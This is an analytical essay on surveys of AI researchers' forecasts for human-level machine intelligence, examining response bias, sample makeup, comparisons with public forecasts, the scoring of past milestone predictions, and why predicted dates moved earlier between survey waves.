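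In its October 2025 FAQ, AI Impacts rejects the criticism that ESPAI's response rate is low. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. A similarly sized survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a 4% response rate. These comparisons show that ESPAI's rate is normal for a survey of its kind, but its sample could still be biased.

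### What non-response can do to a date

Let r be the response rate, F_R the average probability that respondents give to HLMI by some year, and F_N the average that the others would have given. The average for everyone invited is

F = r × F_R + (1 − r) × F_N.

In 2023, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. If the 85% who did not respond would have said 40%, the average for everyone invited would have been 41.5%. The published curve rises by almost two percentage points a year before 2047 and more slowly afterwards, so a drop of 8.5 points would move the 50% date at least four years later, and probably nearer ten. With a response rate of 10% instead of 15%, the average would be 41%, so the size of the bias depends much more on how far the two groups disagree than on which of these response rates applies.

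The 2023 survey team looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents to find out which groups were under-represented. People in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

Differences in response rates between groups shift the overall forecast only if those groups also give different dates. Grace and colleagues found no significant link between most of these traits and people's views on HLMI, but some of their checks were weak. The comparison by citations split about 230 people into four groups, and answers vary so much that a difference of several years could easily go unnoticed.

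Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They made up 39% of those whose region the team could compare, and correcting for an 84% response would raise that to about 46%. That increase would make the pooled date less than a year earlier. AI Impacts points out that this bias makes the published date slightly too late, which is the opposite of the usual criticism.

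Comparing the public profiles of respondents and non-respondents can't show whether people's views about HLMI affected their decision to answer, which is the bias that would matter most. One researcher might answer because she expects HLMI soon, while another with the same region, career and citation count deletes the email because he thinks the question is silly.

AI Impacts tries to prevent this by describing the survey's subject only as "the future of AI progress". That description hides the questions about extinction, which most worry the survey's critics, better than the questions about dates. The 2023 invitation also linked to the abstract of the 2016 paper, which is entirely about when machines will reach various levels of performance. Anyone who followed the link could guess that the new survey would ask similar questions, and had just read the dates forecast in the earlier one.

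Another reply in the FAQ has the same limitation. AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little about those impacts gave a median risk of extinction or similar disempowerment of 5%, the same as the whole sample. This is good evidence that the 5% figure is not due to enthusiasts, but the comparison does not test the 2047 date. The anonymised data are public, so anyone could repeat the check for HLMI.

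Drop-out during the survey is a smaller worry. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished, compared with 73% in 2022, but 62% gave usable answers to the HLMI question in both years. This suggests that most people who left early in 2022 had already got past the timing questions.

A more direct test would compare the people who answered at once with those who answered only after the last of the team's reminders, of which there were at least four. If the второй group gave later dates, people who never answered might well give later dates still. The team offered respondents $50 for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes, and AI Impacts also suggests paying some people much more and measuring the effect. Asking non-respondents for their reasons has not worked so far. In 2024 the team gave them a link for this, and 12 people used it. Two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected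 from such research.

### From two venues to six

The survey added four venues in 2023, which might explain why the HLMI date fell by 13 years from 2022. To check, Grace and colleagues compared 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original conferences, with those from the added venues. The two groups' 50% dates differed by a quarter of a year for HLMI and by 6.3 years for FAOL. Even if the added venues lowered the FAOL date by the full 6.3 years, more than 41 years of its 48-year drop would remain.

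The 2023 drop therefore remains after accounting for the change of venues. The mix of respondents may still have differed between the two years, because the people who publish at a conference change and so do their reasons for replying, but the difference would have to be extreme to produce a 13-year move. With an 11-year gap between regions, for example, raising the share of respondents educated in Asia by ten percentage points would move the pooled date by only about a year.

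### Researchers at the leading companies

Portfolio reports that the people who ran the 2024 survey think it under-represents researchers at the companies building the most advanced models. Those companies now publish less at the six venues, so fewer of their staff are invited. The 2023 comparison suggests that people in industry are also less likely to reply when invited.

Their absence probably makes the dates later. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers at leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth, in which AI systems speed up their own development. Portfolio also reports that the median expert on the LEAP panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading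 AI companies do. Neither result directly compares HLMI dates, and heads of companies may not think like their employees.

Adding the missing staff would still not change the pooled date much. If they made up a tenth of a complete sample and gave HLMI an 80% chance of arriving by 2042, while everyone else gave it 50%, the average would rise to 53%. That would bring the pooled date forward by perhaps two or three years.

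It would make a larger difference if company researchers know something that the others don't, because their answers should then get more weight. They might know more. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes staff at leading companies handing core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and some of them handing over all their coding. A university researcher may not have worked that way or seen the newest internal models. But company researchers see the systems succeed mostly at their company's own kind of work, so they are better placed to judge the automation of programming than of plumbing.

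### Regions and specialists

The regional difference is one of the most consistent results in the series. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America. In 2016 the two groups' forecasts were 44 years apart. The gap in 2023 was 11 years, but that figure compares Asia with all other regions combined, so the two figures don't show how much the difference has narrowed. Nobody has explained the difference. Because all these respondents publish at the same conferences, it counts against the idea that technical knowledge determines the date they predict.

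Müller and Bostrom's survey is the clearest case of uneven response rates shifting a forecast date. Toby Walsh notes in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that 64% of those invited from a conference on artificial general intelligence replied, compared with 31% overall. Those rates and the 170 replies imply that conference participants made up about a fifth of the people invited but 42% of the respondents. They also gave earlier dates than the rest. Only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the hundred most cited authors in AI.

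Specialists in general intelligence may expect it early because they understand the problem better, or they may have entered the field because they already expected it early. Either way, they received about twice the weight they should have for an estimate of what AI researchers as a whole thought in 2013.

### The public's earlier dates

The experts in Walsh's early 2017 survey were 200 authors from AI conferences and 101 robotics specialists, and both groups gave 50% dates in the 2060s. He also surveyed 548 readers of The Conversation, a news site that publishes articles by academics, and their 50% date was 2039. Those readers were not typical of the public. About 85% of the site's readers have a degree, and the respondents found the survey through an article about a program that beat top poker players. The article ended by inviting readers to predict which jobs machines would take.

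*High-level machine intelligence*, part of the research organisation GovAI's 2019 report on American attitudes, used a broader sample of 2,000 Americans. They estimated how likely it was that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person by certain years. Their median probabilities were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. The probability reached 50% in 2026 when the answers were combined by the method ESPAI used in 2016.

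The 2026 date comes from a fitted curve, because the shortest period respondents were asked about was ten years, ending in 2028. If many people wrote 50% for that first period just to mean "I don't know", the fitted date would fall near the end of the period whatever its length. The 195 respondents with a degree in computing or engineering gave somewhat lower probabilities, especially for 2068, for which their median was 73%.

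By October 2026 the event had not happened. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success meant the work was minimally sufficient, a lower standard than beating the median person, and the study excluded physical work. Newer systems do better, and the best now complete some AI research tasks that take experts days. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

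This counts only mildly against the public's forecast, which gave its event an even chance of not happening by 2026. The 2016 researchers' curve gave HLMI about an 11% chance of arriving by then, and so about an 89% chance of not arriving. If machines still fall short at the end of the year, the result will favour the researchers' forecast by 89 to 50, or a little under two to one. Even that ratio overstates the researchers' advantage, because their event was harder to reach.

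The public sometimes expects slower progress than experts do. In LEAP, it expected less progress on 71% of the forecasts. The median member of the public thought that generative AI would assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, while the median expert said 18%. Opinion may have shifted since 2018, or people may predict faster progress when asked about a distant, loosely defined machine than when asked about the workplace in the next few years.

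### Building AI and forecasting it

AI researchers know which methods have failed, what the latest systems can do and how misleading demonstrations can be. This should help them predict whether a machine will fold laundry within five years. But when HLMI arrives also depends on future investment, chip prices, regulation and how hard other people's jobs are, and AI researchers' training covers none of these.

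Stating probabilities is a separate skill that requires forecasters to turn vague confidence into a number, keep their numbers consistent and learn from being scored. Researchers rarely practise this on dates decades away, and the conflicting answers to ESPAI's two question forms suggest that many have not mastered it. Grace and colleagues cite earlier research in which subject experts forecast poorly. In an interview about the first wave, Grace said that such guesses should count as only weak evidence (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn’t a great guide*).

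Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field or citations on HLMI forecasts. If more knowledge of AI led people towards a particular date, the most experienced researchers might differ from newcomers, so the result hints that more knowledge does not do this. The evidence is weak because the groups were small, and the result is also consistent with everyone in the sample already having the relevant knowledge.

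Even if each forecast is poor, the average may be better, because individual errors can cancel out. But errors that people share don't cancel. If each person's error has a standard deviation of σ and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average of n people has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If σ were 20 years and ρ were 0.25, both invented values, the average of ESPAI's 1,714 HLMI answers in 2023 would typically be wrong by about 10 years, and adding more answers would barely reduce that error. Some correlation is likely because AI researchers read the same papers and watch the same product launches. A large sample reduces the effect of individual carelessness much more than the effect of optimism or pessimism shared across the field. Only forecasts whose dates have passed can show whether experts or practised forecasters are more accurate.

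AI Impacts defends asking researchers anyway. It argues that policy already depends on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. This is a reasonable case for using the survey as a rough estimate, and AI Impacts does not claim that it is more than that.

### Reasons to lean early or late

Forecasts of early dates can be useful to people who work in AI. A company that expects to automate most work within a few years can raise more money and recruit more easily than one that expects it to take fifty. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI also find it easier to attract funding if the danger seems near.

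Experts also have professional reasons to predict later dates. Predicting a breakthrough that doesn't come makes a scientist look more foolish than predicting one too late, a mistake many respected scientists have made. Walsh notes that funding for AI research collapsed in past "winters", when progress fell short of public expectations, and he urges researchers to dampen those expectations. Experts who dislike regulation may also prefer a distant date because it makes new laws seem less urgent.

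Because ESPAI is anonymous, respondents have much less reason to give answers they don't believe, though their employers and research communities can still influence what they sincerely believe. They receive $50 whatever they answer, so they gain nothing by being right. Commercial motives are more likely to affect public statements by company executives, although an executive with a commercial reason to forecast 2030 may still be correct.

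Critics have also asked whether the survey team leans towards the views of its funders, which were Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for the 2022 and 2023 waves. AI Impacts answers that it has little need to please anyone because money for this work has been easy to find, and that it spends much of the money on payments meant to reduce bias. The team published its questions and data and registered its 2023 analysis in advance, which is better reassurance than an argument about its motives.

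A possible non-financial bias is that researchers overestimate how hard their own work is to automate compared with other jobs. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, respondents to the 2023 survey most often named computing and mathematical jobs (91 mentions), followed by science (77) and health care (56). Researchers may know better than anyone how hard it is to automate their work, or they may be less aware of the difficulties of other jobs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* argues that AI research may instead be automated before most other work because it is largely digital and its results are easy to measure.

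## How earlier forecasts compare with what happened

People have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, so many of the predicted dates have passed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which is close to the definition of HLMI. The same year the statistician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that before the century ended someone would build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. His 50% date was therefore 2000 or earlier.

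These predictions gave AI researchers a reputation for expecting such machines too soon. But they are poor evidence about researchers in general, because people quote them for having been wrong. If someone predicted in 1965 that the machines were a century away, nobody can check the forecast until 2065, and few people had reason to quote it.

### A poll from 1972

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported the earliest known survey, a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, they were roughly divided between expecting human-level computing in 20 years, in 50 years and in more than 50 years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that Michie polled people at a lecture series in London, but AI Impacts says it is unclear whether he ran the poll.

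The median answer in Michie's poll was 50 years. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that this is longer than the wait found in almost all later surveys, and that almost three quarters of the respondents had predicted dates that were still in the future when she wrote. The poll seems to have offered only five options, so some people who chose 50 years may have meant 35.

The record looks worse now than it did in 2015 because the median date, 2022, has passed without human-level AI. Only the respondents who said "more than 50 years", roughly a third of the group, could still be right. If HLMI arrives in 2042, as forecast in the latest ESPAI wave, the median respondent of 1972 will have predicted 50 years for something that took 70, which would be a much milder early bias than Simon's.

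### The cluster at 15 to 25 years

The best-known study of past predictions, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range and the median expert's answer if the source was a group of experts. A survey of dozens of people therefore had the same weight as a remark by one journalist.

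About a third of the predictions Armstrong and Sotala examined said AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The fifteen predictions that had already failed clustered in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because, of the 55 predictions where they could estimate the person's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the person's expected death.

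Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging result, that experts and non-experts gave nearly identical predictions, was based on a mistaken comparison. They reported that 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts chose the 16-to-25-year range. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the data contained no column for expertise. The column they apparently used recorded how each person had reached a prediction, and the 62 "experts" were the entries marked as resting on expert authority, without further argument. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made the error.

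Armstrong then divided the predictions by the kind of person who had made them.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Specialists in general intelligence favour near dates twice as often as other AI researchers, who are the group most like ESPAI's respondents. Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse, but he still sees a tendency to predict dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except "others".

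The 15 failures don't show how often the forecasters were wrong, because by 2012 only short-range or very old forecasts could have failed. A prediction made in 1980 for 2040 was still open, and so were most of the 95 predictions. The study could still show that forecasters disagreed by decades and that many chose dates a similar number of years ahead.

The collection also depends on which predictions people publish. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives five reasons to expect people to publish more early dates than late ones. One is that people tend to state beliefs they think others don't share, and "AI is not coming soon" is rarely news. Surveys avoid much of this bias because they count everyone who replies. AI Impacts found that the median dates from public statements were less than a decade earlier than those from surveys. Choosing people who are already enthusiastic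 about AI has a larger effect, which AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* estimates at around two decades.

Grace also argues that Michie's poll deserves more weight than the collection's other early predictions if the two differ on what researchers of the time believed. The poll has 63 respondents, while the collection contains only 11 other predictions from before 1980.

There is good evidence that famous individuals and enthusiasts tended to predict dates that were too early, and some evidence that the computer scientists of 1972 did too. None of this evidence comes from ESPAI's own respondents, whose forecasts of narrow milestones provide a more direct test.

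### How to score a 50% date

A forecaster's 50% date for a milestone is the date by which she gives it a 50% chance of happening. If her probabilities are right, about half of her milestones will arrive after their 50% dates, so a single missed date doesn't show that she was wrong. If all of them arrived early, her dates would be biased late. The split also varies by chance. With ten independent milestones, two to eight will arrive in time in about 98% of cases, so only a very lopsided result is evidence of bias.

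Checking only the dates that have passed can also mislead. If a milestone with a 50% date of 2050 arrives in 2025, the forecast was far too late, but a scorer who waits until 2050 will miss it for 25 years. A fairer method takes the probability that each forecast gave to arrival by today and adds these up:

expected number = F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t).

If many more milestones have arrived than this total, the forecasts ran late. If many fewer have, they ran early.

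ESPAI also has no one to judge whether a task has been achieved. Respondents forecast when each task will be feasible. A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but labs may not have tried some feasible tasks because they had no interest in them. Scoring forecasts by demonstrations therefore makes them look a little more premature than they were.

### Ten milestones

The 2016 dates in the table come from the median waits reported by Grace and colleagues, counted from mid-2016. The date for the payment site comes from the 2023 wave. The outcomes are judgements based on public demonstrations.

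| Milestone | 50% date | What happened | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not met in time | People still won the yearly contest against programs |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Met in 2019 | A program beat professionals at a six-player table |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not met in time | No robot had shown that speed on ordinary clothes |
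| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, from a video of the screen | 2022 | Not shown in time | The best program did not play from video |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Probably met by 2023 | Comparisons with human translators, mostly on news |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Met in 2020 | A program beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set |
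| Write a history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Met in 2023 | Top grade on a US school exam that includes essays |
| Build a payment-processing website from a specification | 2028 | Probably met by 2026 | General performance on software tasks |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 2034 | Open | No known demonstration |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Met in 2025 | Marks on a past paper |

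Seven of the ten forecast dates have passed. Machines met four of those seven milestones on time and missed three. They also seem to have already met two of the three milestones whose dates are still ahead.

Some of these judgements depend on how literally one reads the question. The poker program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019, but no machine has won the World Series of Poker. AlphaStar, a program by the AI company DeepMind, ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft II players that same year, but it received data directly from the game instead of working from an image of the screen. DeepMind then moved on to other things. A lab might have been able to meet the full condition by 2022 if it had wanted to, so this milestone may have become feasible without anyone demonstrating it.

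The Go question in the 2016 survey is about learning from little experience, because the machine is allowed only as many practice games as a top human has played. DeepMind's AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, a few weeks before the survey began, but that victory does not settle the question. Grace and colleagues told respondents that Lee had probably played about 50,000 games and AlphaGo about a hundred million.

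The essay milestone was reached about three years earlier than forecast. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had earned the highest grade on the Advanced Placement US History exam, which American pupils take at the end of school. The milestone also requires the essay to pass plagiarism detectors. A newly written essay passes software that looks for copied text, but it may not pass software that looks for machine writing, which hardly existed when the survey team wrote the question.

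No single test can settle the translation question, which covers most types of text in most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech. By 2020 researchers had a system whose translations of English news into Czech rivalled those of professionals. The payment site is the least certain of the ten. AI systems now write and connect all the parts of such a site, but the specification also requires the site to be secure, and nobody has set a standard test for that.

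The Putnam forecast was by far the least accurate. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human score was 90. The model was tested after the competition, so it did not win under exam conditions, but the result still came about 24 years before the 50% date. Expert assessments of AI in competition mathematics went out of date quickly in these years. Grace and colleagues note that a leading annual review of AI, published in April 2024, said machines still trailed people in competition mathematics. Three months later DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

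A 24-year miss does not mean that the respondents thought the event impossible. Suppose their pooled forecast followed an exponential curve with a median of 33.8 years. The probability of arrival within nine and a half years would then be

1 − 2^(−9.5/33.8) ≈ 18%.

On the same assumption, the forecast for laundry gave a 28% chance that robots would still be unable to do it in October 2026. Neither result would be very surprising on its own. The errors are more informative when compared by task. Machines were ahead of the forecasts on the language and mathematics milestones but behind on laundry, the one that requires handling objects.

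### All the milestones due by 2026

Ten hand-picked milestones may not be representative of all 32. In 2016, respondents gave 20 of the 32 at least an even chance of being reached within ten years, and the dates at which the forecast chance reached 50% had passed for all 20 by the summer of 2026. If each forecast followed an exponential curve, respondents expected between 12 and 13 of the 20 to be reached by October 2026.

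On a reasonable reading of the questions, machines have met at least ten milestones: poker, the Atari games, translation, the history essay, transcribing speech, reading text aloud, writing simple Python programs, and answering three kinds of factual question. Four others lack a clear demonstration: Angry Birds, StarCraft from video, folding laundry, and assembling any LEGO set. The remaining six are hard to judge. Telephone banking, for example, requires the machine to handle unusual requests without annoying customers more than a person would. The total is therefore between 10 and 16, a range that includes the forecast.

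Overall, the 2016 respondents' forecasts show no clear early or late bias over ten years, which is a better record than the reputation of AI forecasting would suggest. This may be partly luck. Large language models account for at least six of the ten clear successes, so those milestones are closer to one test of the forecasts than to six independent ones. If these models had arrived five years later, the same forecasts would look much too early.

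Forecasts from later surveys are harder to score because the survey team kept asking about the old milestones, including any that machines had already met. The 50% dates for 15 of 18 tasks were later than in 2016. However, each fitted curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, so its 50% date can't be in the past, even for a milestone already met. If 2016 respondents expected a program to meet the poker milestone by 2020 and one did so in 2019, any date given by 2023 respondents would still count as a move later, even though the milestone was met early.

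In those later answers, a respondent who knew about the 2019 poker result and accepted it could have given a wait of zero or a probability of 100%, but many evidently gave neither. They may have required an actual World Series title, or they may not have followed poker programs. Respondents answered about tasks drawn at random, whatever their speciality, and a researcher who publishes on medical imaging has no special reason to know how well machines play poker.

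### Forecasts made with the latest systems in view

Unlike ESPAI's 2016 respondents, the experts on the LEAP panel can use modern language models, and some of their forecasts have much shorter deadlines. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about a measure devised by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI system completes 80% of the time.

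The best system managed tasks of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's median forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

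The question remains open until the end of December, and the record can rise only if METR tests a better model. But all three groups' forecasts were probably too low. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year means doubling about every seven months, and the Mythos preview doubled the record within three weeks. Part of that jump is due to timing, since this measure rises in steps when companies release models.

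Another answer from the same survey suggests a stronger late bias. The median expert gave an even chance that a system would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in the middle of 2030 would require a doubling time of almost three years, about five times as long as the experts expected for 2026. Superforecasters said 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown, and the public said 2037. The medians for the two questions may come from different people, and some experts may have good reasons to expect progress to slow. Experts may also have extended the recent trend for a few months and then relied on a general sense that large changes take a long time.

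### Jobs

Forecasts about work need separate treatment because machines may not be used for every task they can do. In 2018, respondents to a survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues expected the share of paid tasks that AI could do to rise from 21.5% to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The 40% was a forecast of what AI would be able to do by 2023, and the share of work that machines had taken over by then was far lower.

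*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 to measure how much had changed.

| Executives' reports about their own firms | |
|---|---|
| Firm uses AI | 69% |
| No effect on employment over the past three years | more than 90% |
| No effect on sales per employee over the past three years | 89% |
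| Expected change in employment over the next three years | −0.7% |
| Expected change in productivity over the next three years | +1.4% |

More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves, for an average of an hour and a half a week. They expected AI to cut seven jobs per 1,000 staff by about the start of 2029, which comes to about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American employees who answered the same questions instead expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

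An executive may not notice a small effect, or may not know whether AI caused it. If a firm hires fewer juniors but keeps its current staff, she may report no effect on employment. Yotzov and colleagues point out that recent estimates of how many firms use AI differ by more than a factor of ten, depending on how researchers choose the firms and word the question. Still, a large loss of jobs would be hard for nine executives in ten to miss.

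Experts underestimated AI's progress in language and mathematics, but the 2016 respondents' forecasts for laundry, and probably for LEGO, were too early. The record therefore only partly supports the popular summary that experts underestimate what AI will be able to do and expect employers to use it sooner than they do. The evidence for the claim about employers is mainly well-known individual predictions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists ten years later.

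Surveys offer much less evidence about how earlier forecasts of adoption turned out, because most surveys ask about feasibility. The closest evidence comes from questions that Gruetzemacher and colleagues included to test their respondents' skill. They asked for the probability that cars able to drive themselves within a limited area would be available by the end of 2019, and that cars able to drive themselves anywhere would be available by the end of 2021. No company had sold a car that could drive itself anywhere by the end of 2021. But that doesn't make a 10% forecast wrong, and a handful of questions is too few to show whether someone's probabilities are reliable.

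ESPAI's forecasts for occupations can't be judged yet. The 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do the work of truck drivers by 2027 and of retail salespeople by 2031. The number of people still in those jobs won't be enough to show whether the forecasts were accurate, because the forecasts are about feasibility.

### From milestones to HLMI

HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it can't arrive before the last task falls. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the dates on which machines master each task, then

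T(HLMI) ≥ the latest of T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ.

Earlier-than-expected success on most tasks therefore does not bring HLMI forward if machines still cannot do one task. Suppose the only two tasks in the world were the Putnam competition and folding laundry. The 2016 forecasts were 2050 for the Putnam and 2022 for laundry, which implied that machines would master both by 2050. Machines mastered the Putnam in 2025. If they master laundry in 2030, the forecast for the pair will have been 20 years too late, even though the forecast for laundry was eight years too early.

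The accuracy of an HLMI forecast depends on how well researchers judge the tasks that machines will master last. In the 2023 wave, researchers gave some of the latest dates to solving a famous open problem in mathematics, proving publishable theorems, writing a machine-learning paper and wiring a house. The first three are intellectual tasks of a kind that AI has tended to achieve earlier than forecast. Wiring a house is physical work, and the few results so far suggest that forecasts for physical tasks have been too early. If robotics turns out to be the last obstacle, faster-than-expected progress in mathematics is no reason to expect HLMI before 2042.

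Another problem is that most of the milestones with known outcomes had 50% dates within ten years, while the latest forecasts for HLMI and FAOL are for 18 and 74 years ahead. The Putnam is the only long-range milestone in the table that machines have met, and its forecast date was 24 years too late. One case can't establish a general pattern, and it comes from a biased sample, because the only 2016 forecasts for dates after 2040 that can be scored so far are those that proved too late.

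Researchers also have less evidence to guide their forecasts of HLMI. Armstrong and Sotala draw on psychological research showing that experts predict best when they get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts. Someone forecasting translation can watch the error rates fall each year, but nobody has seen HLMI arrive and learned how far off their forecast was. Armstrong and Sotala add that people are fairly good at predicting results that need only more work and money, and bad at predicting those that need a new idea. Grace and colleagues see some hope here, since progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been surprisingly regular over long periods, regardless of individual breakthroughs. The record on milestones such as essays and Atari games is therefore informative about HLMI if HLMI mostly needs more of what labs already do, but of little use if it needs an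 idea that nobody has had.

In 2016 Grace and colleagues hoped that the milestones would eventually show which individual experts were reliable. Analysts could then give more weight to those experts' HLMI forecasts. The survey's design makes this difficult because each milestone went to a random few dozen respondents. The average person dated fewer than four milestones, which is too few to distinguish skill from luck. AI Impacts could fix this in a future wave by giving every respondent the same ten milestones, all likely to be settled within three years, and keeping the answers linked to their HLMI forecasts.

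## Why the predicted dates moved earlier

The 50% date for HLMI was 2061 in the first ESPAI wave and 2042 in the latest. To judge how far researchers changed their minds, it helps to estimate the date they would have given in 2024 if all they had learned since the first wave was that HLMI had not arrived.

### The date to expect without news

Suppose a researcher thinks that HLMI has the same chance, h, of arriving in any given year, as long as it hasn't arrived already. The chance that n years pass without it is (1 − h)^n, and her 50% date is the year in which this falls to one half:

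(1 − h)^n = 1/2.

In 2016 the forecaster's 50% date was 45 years away, which makes h, the yearly chance of HLMI arriving, about 1.5%. A year later HLMI still hasn't arrived and she still puts the yearly chance at 1.5%, so her 50% date is still 45 years away and has moved from 2061 to 2062. By 2024 it has moved to 2069, although her opinion of the technology hasn't changed.

The date of 2042 is 27 years earlier than 2069, but only 19 years earlier than the previously published date of 2061. The 19-year change understates the revision, because even keeping the date at 2061 would have meant raising the yearly chance from 1.5% to 1.9%.

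The yearly chance of HLMI in the pooled 2016 forecast was not quite constant. A constant 1.5% a year would have given HLMI a 13% chance by 2025, but respondents gave it 10%, so they expected the yearly chance to rise. A smooth curve through their 10% and 50% dates gives a no-news date of about 2067 for 2024, which makes the revision 25 years instead of 27. Assuming a constant chance is close enough for comparing the waves. Each row below starts from the date in the previous wave.

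| Between waves | 50% date for HLMI without news | 50% date respondents gave | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 2067 | 2060 | 7 |
| 2022 to 2023 | 2061 | 2047 | 14 |
| 2023 to 2024 | 2048 | 2042 | 6 |

Researchers' expected wait was already shortening before 2022, by a little over a year for each year that passed, although the usual account is that their views stood still until then. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) made this point at the time, noting that the wait had shortened by about eight years while the predicted date hardly moved. The change after 2022 was much faster.

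The predicted date for FAOL, by contrast, first moved later. In their later paper, Grace and colleagues put the 2016 date at 2136, so the no-news date in 2022 was 2142. Respondents gave 2164, which was 22 years later. The predicted date then moved 49 years earlier than the no-news date in 2023 and another 19 years earlier in 2024.

Respondents in 2023 thought an early arrival of HLMI more likely than those in 2016 had, even though the date for a 10% chance moved from 2025 in the first wave to 2027 in the 2023 wave. That date was nine years away in 2016, about seven in 2022 and four in 2023. Without news, it would still have been nine years away in 2023, which would have made it 2032. The date also had little room to move earlier, since keeping it at 2025 in October 2023 would have meant giving HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within about two years. The forecast curve did become steeper, because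 its middle moved much further than its beginning.

### Revisions a forecaster can see coming

A forecaster with consistent beliefs can't expect to raise her probability later. If she did, she should raise it now.

Suppose she gives HLMI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and a report on AI progress is due next year. She thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the report will show rapid progress, in which case she would go up to 70%. Otherwise she would go down to 30%. Her average probability after reading it is

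0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%,

which is what she says today. If an ordinary report would instead leave her at 45%, the average would be about 51%, and there would be no reason to go on saying 40% until the report came out.

The rule is about the average revision, so she can still think that one direction is more likely. In the example she has a three-in-four chance of revising down, but the average change is zero because the downward step is smaller than the upward one.

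It also applies to probabilities, not dates. The researcher who assumes a constant yearly chance of HLMI knows that she will probably announce a later 50% date next year, and this is not a mistake. In 2016 she gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2061. If it hasn't arrived a year later, her probability for 2061 falls to 49.2%. But there was also a 1.5% chance that HLMI would arrive during that year and raise the probability to 100%, so the weighted average of the two outcomes is still 50%. A consistent forecaster should therefore see her date move slightly later in most years, and a field whose date for human-level AI keeps moving later is not necessarily forecasting badly.

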